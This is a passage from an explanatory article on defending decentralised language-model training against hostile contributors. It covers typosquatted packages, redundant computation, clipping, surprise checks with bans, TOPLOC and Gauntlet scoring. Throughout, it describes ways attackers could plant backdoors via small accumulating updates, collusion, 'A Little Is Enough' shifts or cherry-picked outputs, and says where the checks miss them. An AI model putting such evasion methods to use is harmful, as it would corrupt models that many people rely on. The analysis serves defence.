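Users can also install the wrong package. On 6 August 2025, attackers published five imitations of Bittensor packages within 25 minutes, under names such as "bitensor" and "qbittensor", according to Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Using Typosquatted PyPI Packages to Steal Cryptocurrency from Bittensor Wallets*. Signing the real package does not help someone who mistypes its name. A project can reduce the risk by giving volunteers an installation file that contains the exact package name and fingerprint, so they don't have to type the name themselves.

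### Why authorise people anyway?

Supporters of authorisation can accept all these failures and still have a good case. An operator who knows the contributors can find out who sent a bad update and exclude that person. Admitting fewer people also leaves fewer possible attackers. If each participant independently has a chance $p$ of being hostile, the chance that a run with $n$ participants includes at least one hostile person is

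$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the proportion of hostile people, $p$, is one in a thousand, the chance of admitting at least one is about 5% with 50 participants and 63% with 1,000. Careful recruitment should also lower $p$. These measures reduce the risk, but only to a limited extent, since a single hostile participant was enough to plant a hidden trigger in the *Ghost in the Cloud* experiments.

These advantages hold up unevenly.

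| Failure | Can the operator identify the attacker? | Does exclusion work? | Are there fewer possible attackers? | What helps further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Usually, if people have separate accounts | Yes, once someone notices | Yes | A second approver for code; logs the insider can't edit |
| Stolen credentials | No, the log names the victim | It stops the thief but also shuts out the victim | Partly, since an outsider must first steal an account | A second proof of identity; short-lived passes; logs of new keys and unusual logins |
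| Duplicate accounts | Only the accounts, unless something links them | Weakly, since the other accounts remain | Only if extra accounts are expensive | A stronger identity check; a fixed share for each institution |
| Compromised release | Not from contributors' accounts | No, it removes the victims | No, the attacker needn't join | Signed releases; a second approver for each release; logs of who published what |

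Authorisation is most useful against insiders, because the operator can connect an action to a person who has something to lose. It is least useful against a compromised release, because the authorised contributors are the victims. An operator with little time should therefore protect the release process before adding stricter checks on volunteers. The lab could require two of its four researchers to sign each new client, using keys on separate devices, so that one stolen laptop or one malicious researcher would not be enough to send code to 50 homes.

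Logs help with all four failures, but only if an attacker can't rewrite them. The lab could send its login and release records to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The script for falsifying timestamps that former ByteDance employees describe would be useless against a copy the attacker couldn't reach. Somebody still has to read the logs. The tampered Bittensor package had been public for about six weeks when the money started to disappear.

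## Can strangers take part if their work is checked instead?

Identity checks and allowlists turn away attackers but also honest people, such as hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them. Supporters of open admission would let such people join without approval and judge them by the work they return.

In the Covenant-72B paper, Lidin and colleagues argue that earlier training runs over the internet showed the technology could work but did not achieve wide participation, because the operators chose who could join. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, make a similar argument about running finished models. They say a few organisations with large data centres set the prices, quotas and terms, while many privately owned graphics cards sit idle for much of the day.

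Vetting also takes organisers' time. When Anderson described BOINC in 2018, about 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer computing. Vetting each device for one minute would take one person about six years of full-time work. Anderson estimated that a large project costs about $100,000 a year to run, and that renting the same computing power from Amazon would cost $42 million.

Strangers can contribute ideas too. Volunteers for SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, wrote faster versions of its program for particular processors, and the project later adopted many of these versions.

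A gatekeeper also has the power to refuse anyone, as Pluralis could in the Agora run. Checking contributors' work instead reduces that power only if the people who run the checks can't exclude contributors just as easily.

### Doing the same work twice

BOINC's basic check gives each job to two unrelated computers. If their results agree, the project accepts them. If not, it sends the job to a third computer, and so on, until enough results agree or it reaches a limit. This catches broken machines and lone cheats, because their wrong answers are unlikely to match anyone else's.

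Comparing two machines' answers to the same job can fail if cheats work together. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the machines belong to people who have agreed to return the same false answer. If the server picks two machines at random, the probability that both belong to the group is about $f^2$. For $f = 5\%$, that is 0.25%, or one job in 400.

The third computer adds to the risk. When a colluder and an honest machine disagree, the third machine settles the matter, and it may belong to the group as well. The total chance of accepting the false answer is

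$$f^2+2f(1-f)\cdot f=3f^2-2f^3$$

which is about 0.7% for $f = 5\%$. An attacker with ten of the lab's fifty accounts has $f = 20\%$, and the chance rises to about 10%.

Repeating every job at least halves the computing power available. BOINC can repeat fewer jobs by counting how many results in a row each computer has had confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. According to Anderson, this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. The method suits jobs that are independent of one another. In a training run, each update affects everything after it, so an attacker could work honestly for a month to escape most checks, then send one harmful update that damages the rest of the run.

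A cheat can also pass by guessing if nearly every job has the same answer, as when a project tests whether large numbers are prime. The project can guard against this by also asking for some intermediate results, which a guess at the final answer doesn't supply.

### When honest results differ

Comparing results is simple only if honest contributors' machines return exactly the same numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

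Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes of differing results, including the model of graphics card, the version of NVIDIA's software and the way several cards divide a calculation. The differences start small but can grow as each result feeds into the next.

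BOINC projects can accept results that agree within a set tolerance. That doesn't work for simulations in which tiny differences grow, so BOINC can instead send every copy of a job to computers of the same kind. Tiny differences also grow in training, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. An operator could pair volunteers who own identical cards. But perhaps only two of the lab's fifty accounts have a particular card, and if one attacker owns both, they will be checking their own work.

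### Limiting the size of an update

An operator who can't repeat the work can still limit how much each update changes the model. Treat an update as an arrow whose length, written $\|x\|$, measures its overall size. Suppose the operator shortens any update longer than $C$. If an attacker replaces one honest update $x$ among $n$ with a malicious one $x'$, the average moves by

$$\left\|\frac{x'-x}{n}\right\|\le\frac{\|x'\|+\|x\|}{n}\le\frac{2C}{n}$$

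In the earlier example, 49 volunteers sent 1 and the attacker reversed the average by sending −99. With $C = 1$, the attacker can send no lower than −1, and the average is 0.96 instead of 1. The shift of 0.04 equals $2C/n$. With ten of the fifty accounts, the attacker could pull the average down to 0.6.

However, small shifts add up. Suppose the attacker always pushes the model in a direction that doesn't change its results on the honest volunteers' examples. Each round moves the model by $C/n$, or 0.02, in that direction. After 1,000 rounds it has moved by 20, or 20 times the longest update the operator allows. A backdoor with an unusual trigger word could build up this way.

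Some operators replace the average with a rule that discounts outliers, such as taking the median for each weight. Attackers can get around this with an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which several of them agree on a shift small enough to look like ordinary variation between updates. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that rules which ignore who sent which update can't guarantee every level of accuracy an operator might want, so a better defence has to track individual participants.

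### Surprise checks and bans

Gorbunov and colleagues combined a size limit with surprise checks. The limit restricts the harm in any one step, and the checks eventually remove people who keep causing it. Their protocol needs no trusted server:

1. Each participant computes an update from public data. A published number determines which examples they use, so anyone can repeat the calculation.
2. Before the averaging starts, participants publish fingerprints of their updates, which commit them to those exact numbers.
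3. Each participant averages one slice of the update for the whole group, using a rule that limits the pull of outliers.
4. The group jointly generates a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects some participants as validators and gives each one somebody to check.
5. A validator repeats that person's calculation instead of computing a new update, and makes an accusation if the fingerprints differ.
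6. Everyone else repeats the disputed calculation. If the accusation is true, they ban the accused, and if it is false, they ban the validator.

The averaging rule in the third step finds a centre $x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\right\}=0$$

where $g_i$ is participant $i$'s update. An update further than $\tau$ from the centre counts as if it were only $\tau$ away. With 49 updates of 1, one of −99 and $\tau = 1$, the centre is about 0.98. The participants can also test whether someone averaged their slice dishonestly, and they do so by exchanging a few numbers rather than whole updates.

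In the main experiment, 16 machines trained a small image classifier, and seven of them were malicious. The seven worked honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. Depending on the test, they reversed their updates, trained on wrong labels, used an attack called "A Little Is Enough", or sent one of the following: huge updates in a shared random direction, updates that were 1,000 steps old, or the reverse of the honest machines' average update.

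With one validator per step, an attacker's chance of being checked by an honest validator was roughly 9/16 × 1/16, or 3.5%, at each step. Someone who attacked at every step would last about 28 steps on average. In practice, the group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

Gorbunov and colleagues tried two size limits. With the tighter one, the model needed only one validator to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which took two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The other defences tested failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, the tighter limit lowered final accuracy by about 0.6%.

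In a second experiment, 16 machines trained a language model called ALBERT-large, again with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained from scratch. The experiment left out the "A Little Is Enough" attack because it would be hard to carry out efficiently across real machines.

These are strong results for a group in which almost half the members were hostile, but all participants need access to the full training data, so the method wouldn't work for hospitals. Fingerprints match only if two machines produce exactly the same numbers, so participants would probably need the same kind of hardware. And if an attacker planted part of a backdoor before the ban, that part could remain after the model's accuracy recovered.

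### Making newcomers earn trust

Gorbunov and colleagues proposed a probation period to deal with attackers who return under new names. Newcomers compute updates and publish the updates' fingerprints, but the others leave those updates out of the average and use them only for checks. A newcomer becomes trusted after passing $T$ checks by randomly chosen validators. One missing or incorrect fingerprint leads to a ban. The number of newcomers on probation at any time is at most half the number of trusted participants, and other newcomers wait in a queue.

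Suppose an attacker has one graphics card and two identities. At each step, the attacker does honest work for the first identity with probability $p$, and otherwise for the second. The expected number of identities that become trusted is

$$p^T+(1-p)^T$$

With $T = 10$ and the card's time split equally, this is about 0.002. If the attacker devotes the card to one identity, it is 1. Extra accounts are therefore of little use without extra computing power, and contributors don't have to prove who they are.

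An attacker with many graphics cards can still get many identities through probation. A banned attacker can also return by completing another probation, and malicious validators can approve one another without doing the calculations. Gorbunov and colleagues call the method a heuristic, and their mathematical guarantees don't cover it. They recommend making probation long enough for the model to recover from the previous attack. When almost half the participants were malicious, 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the model needed to recover. The method also has a drawback for honest newcomers, whose work during probation doesn't improve the model.

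### Strangers write text, a trusted cluster changes the weights

An operator can avoid many of these difficulties by giving strangers work that is easier to check than an update. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTELLECT-2*, training a model with 32 billion weights using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Contributors' machines wrote answers to maths and coding problems, and a trusted cluster used the answers to compute the weight updates. Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates, so contributors did more than four-fifths of the work without sending any gradients.

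A contributor might save money by secretly using a smaller model. Prime Intellect's defence was TOPLOC, which relies on checking a text being much faster than generating it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A validator already has the whole text, so it can run all the tokens through the model at once. Jaghouar and colleagues say this can be up to 100 times faster.

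TOPLOC works like this:

1. While the model writes, the contributor's client looks at the numbers in its final layer at intervals of 32 tokens and picks out the 128 largest.
2. The client stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, a formula for a curve that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the final-layer numbers from those 32 tokens.
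3. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model, finds the largest numbers again and compares them with the contributor's.
4. The validator accepts the text if the differences are below set limits.

TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues put 2,000 questions to a Llama model and compared the numbers in its final layer when it wrote the answers with those produced when the answers were checked. The exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers but only 91.5% of all 4,096. In their tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never rejected honest work.

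A valid proof doesn't show that the large model chose the words. A cheat could write the answer with a small model, then run that answer once through the large one to produce the proof. So the validators also check how probable each token was under the large model, because a small model's text contains too many improbable ones. They reject answers that end too early and make sure contributors didn't swap their assigned problems for easier ones.

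The probability check may also catch poisoned answers that the model would have been unlikely to write. But an attacker could presumably have the correct model write many answers and submit only those that suit the attack. Each would pass the check because the model wrote it.

### What random audits miss

To save time, the INTELLECT-2 validators checked only a random sample of the submitted work. Suppose validators audit 10% of batches and recognise every bad one they see. A contributor who sends 20 bad batches escapes detection with probability

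$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

A single bad batch gets through nine times out of ten, and a persistent cheat gets nine through on average before the validators catch one. The chance of never being caught falls to 1% only after 44 bad batches. Random audits are therefore likely to catch people who cheat often, but unlikely to stop a rare, harmful batch.

They also need a penalty to deter anyone. INTELLECT-2 fined contributors whose files failed a check and expelled them from the run. Lin and Zhang calculate how large such a penalty should be in a market where people sell the use of finished models. Cheating on a job doesn't pay if

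$$p\cdot d\cdot(B+E)\ge g$$

where $p$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ is the chance that an audit recognises cheating, $B$ is the worker's deposit, $E$ is the pay the market is still holding back, and $g$ is what the worker gains by cheating.

A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day and is paid a week later always has 14,000 payments at stake. If cheating saves the full price of a job and audits catch 90% of cheats, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, even without a deposit. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety, which is still only about one audit every three days.

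The scheme fails if audits wrongly condemn too many honest jobs. If honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income to mistakes, the limit in this example is 0.9% of honest jobs. Above that, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest workers. The calculation also assumes that cheats want money, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose a week's pay.

### Covenant-72B's scoring system

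The operators of Covenant-72B accepted weight updates from strangers, which is riskier than accepting text. They used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had tried in an open run with 1.2 billion weights. Its main score is the fall in the loss $L$ when a validator tries a participant's update $\Delta$ on a copy of the model:

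$$\text{score}=L(\theta)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta)$$

The small number $\beta$ keeps the test step small. Scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator has time to test only some of the updates (five per round in the smaller run). Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested updates against each other and keeps a rating for each participant, similar to a chess rating.

A second score is meant to expose copying. It rises when a participant's update helps more on their assigned data than on other data, and falls when it doesn't. Someone who copies another person's update will pass this test about half the time, so their score will stay near zero.

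The validator runs quicker checks on more participants. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the participant's weights match its own. Each failure cuts the second score by a quarter, so five in a row remove about three-quarters of it. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by the second score to decide whose updates enter the average and how much cryptocurrency each participant earns. The payment formula favours one strong participant over several weak ones, which discourages splitting hardware among many accounts.

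For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues also scaled updates according to their median length, so that one very large update couldn't dominate. They accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Since 16.9 is below the limit of 20, Gauntlet probably rejected some updates even in rounds that hadn't reached the limit.

At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as the minimum number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one person can hold several identities, so fewer than 70 people may have taken part.

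The finished model did well for its size and training data. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, two models of similar size trained in data centres. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short passage, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. The models from the two runs with restricted admission, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, scored only 32.7% and 24.2% on MMLU. They were smaller and trained on different data, so the gap doesn't show that open admission produces better models.

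The earlier run gives some evidence that strangers contribute more than the operator asks. In its first half, the model improved faster than a centrally trained comparison model. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants were processing extra data or tuning their settings to earn more.

There is much less evidence about dishonest participants. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that seemed poor or dishonest, such as suspected copies. But the participation figures don't separate cheats from people with faulty machines. In the paper on the smaller run, they acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can do harm before the sender's score falls.

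The checks might well miss a backdoor, since the main score rewards any update that lowers the loss on ordinary text. Covenant-72B is good evidence that paid strangers can train a capable model together, but it doesn't show that the checks would stop a skilled saboteur.

### What open runs still restrict

None of these systems accepts everyone unconditionally. Participants in Covenant-72B needed expensive hardware, a registration on the Bittensor blockchain and an online storage account, but their updates entered the average only if the validator selected them. In the smaller Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest deposit of cryptocurrency supplied the list of selected participants. Although registration was open, whoever controlled that validator could presumably exclude someone by leaving them off the list.

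INTELLECT-2 was more tightly controlled. A central program sent each suitable machine a signed invitation, much as Agora's Authorizer issued passes. The servers that distributed the weights accepted connections only from known, active machines. Prime Intellect also relied on trusted validators and a trusted training cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that central coordination requires trust and creates possible points of failure.

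The 2022 protocol comes closest to working without a gatekeeper, because participants check and ban one another. Newcomers must still queue and complete a probation period.

### Which harms the checks cover

| Check | Wrong or oversized results | Skipped or copied work | Hidden behaviour | Many accounts | Malicious code on a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated computation | Catches them unless colluders outvote honest machines | Catches skipped work | Catches it if the data is fixed and results must match closely | Weaker, since one person may check their own work | No protection |
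| Limit on update size | Reduces the damage | No protection | Slows it down | Each account adds to the attacker's influence | No protection |
| Surprise checks with bans | Limits the damage, then removes the sender | Catches it eventually | Catches the sender eventually, but some of the effect may remain | Probation makes each trusted account cost computing power | No protection |
| TOPLOC with audits | Catches text from the wrong model if audited | Catches most shortcuts if audited | May miss carefully selected text | No limit on accounts | No protection |
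| Gauntlet scoring | Usually lowers the sender's score, perhaps after one bad update | Detects it over several rounds | May miss it if ordinary performance improves | Payments discourage it | No protection |

The last column is the same for all five methods because each checks what a machine sends back, and by then a malicious program has already run. Repeated computation makes this worse because it sends the program to two hosts instead of one.

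A fixed, published client that accepts only plain numbers and text may protect the hosts, but volunteers must still trust its developers and release process.

INTELLECT-2's client was published, but the operator's central program could tell contributors' machines which container to start and what command to run in it, so the client was not limited to a fixed list of tasks. The machines also ran code the model had written to solve programming problems. They ran it in a sandbox, which Jaghouar and colleagues considered sufficient for simple exercises but not for tasks that need file access.
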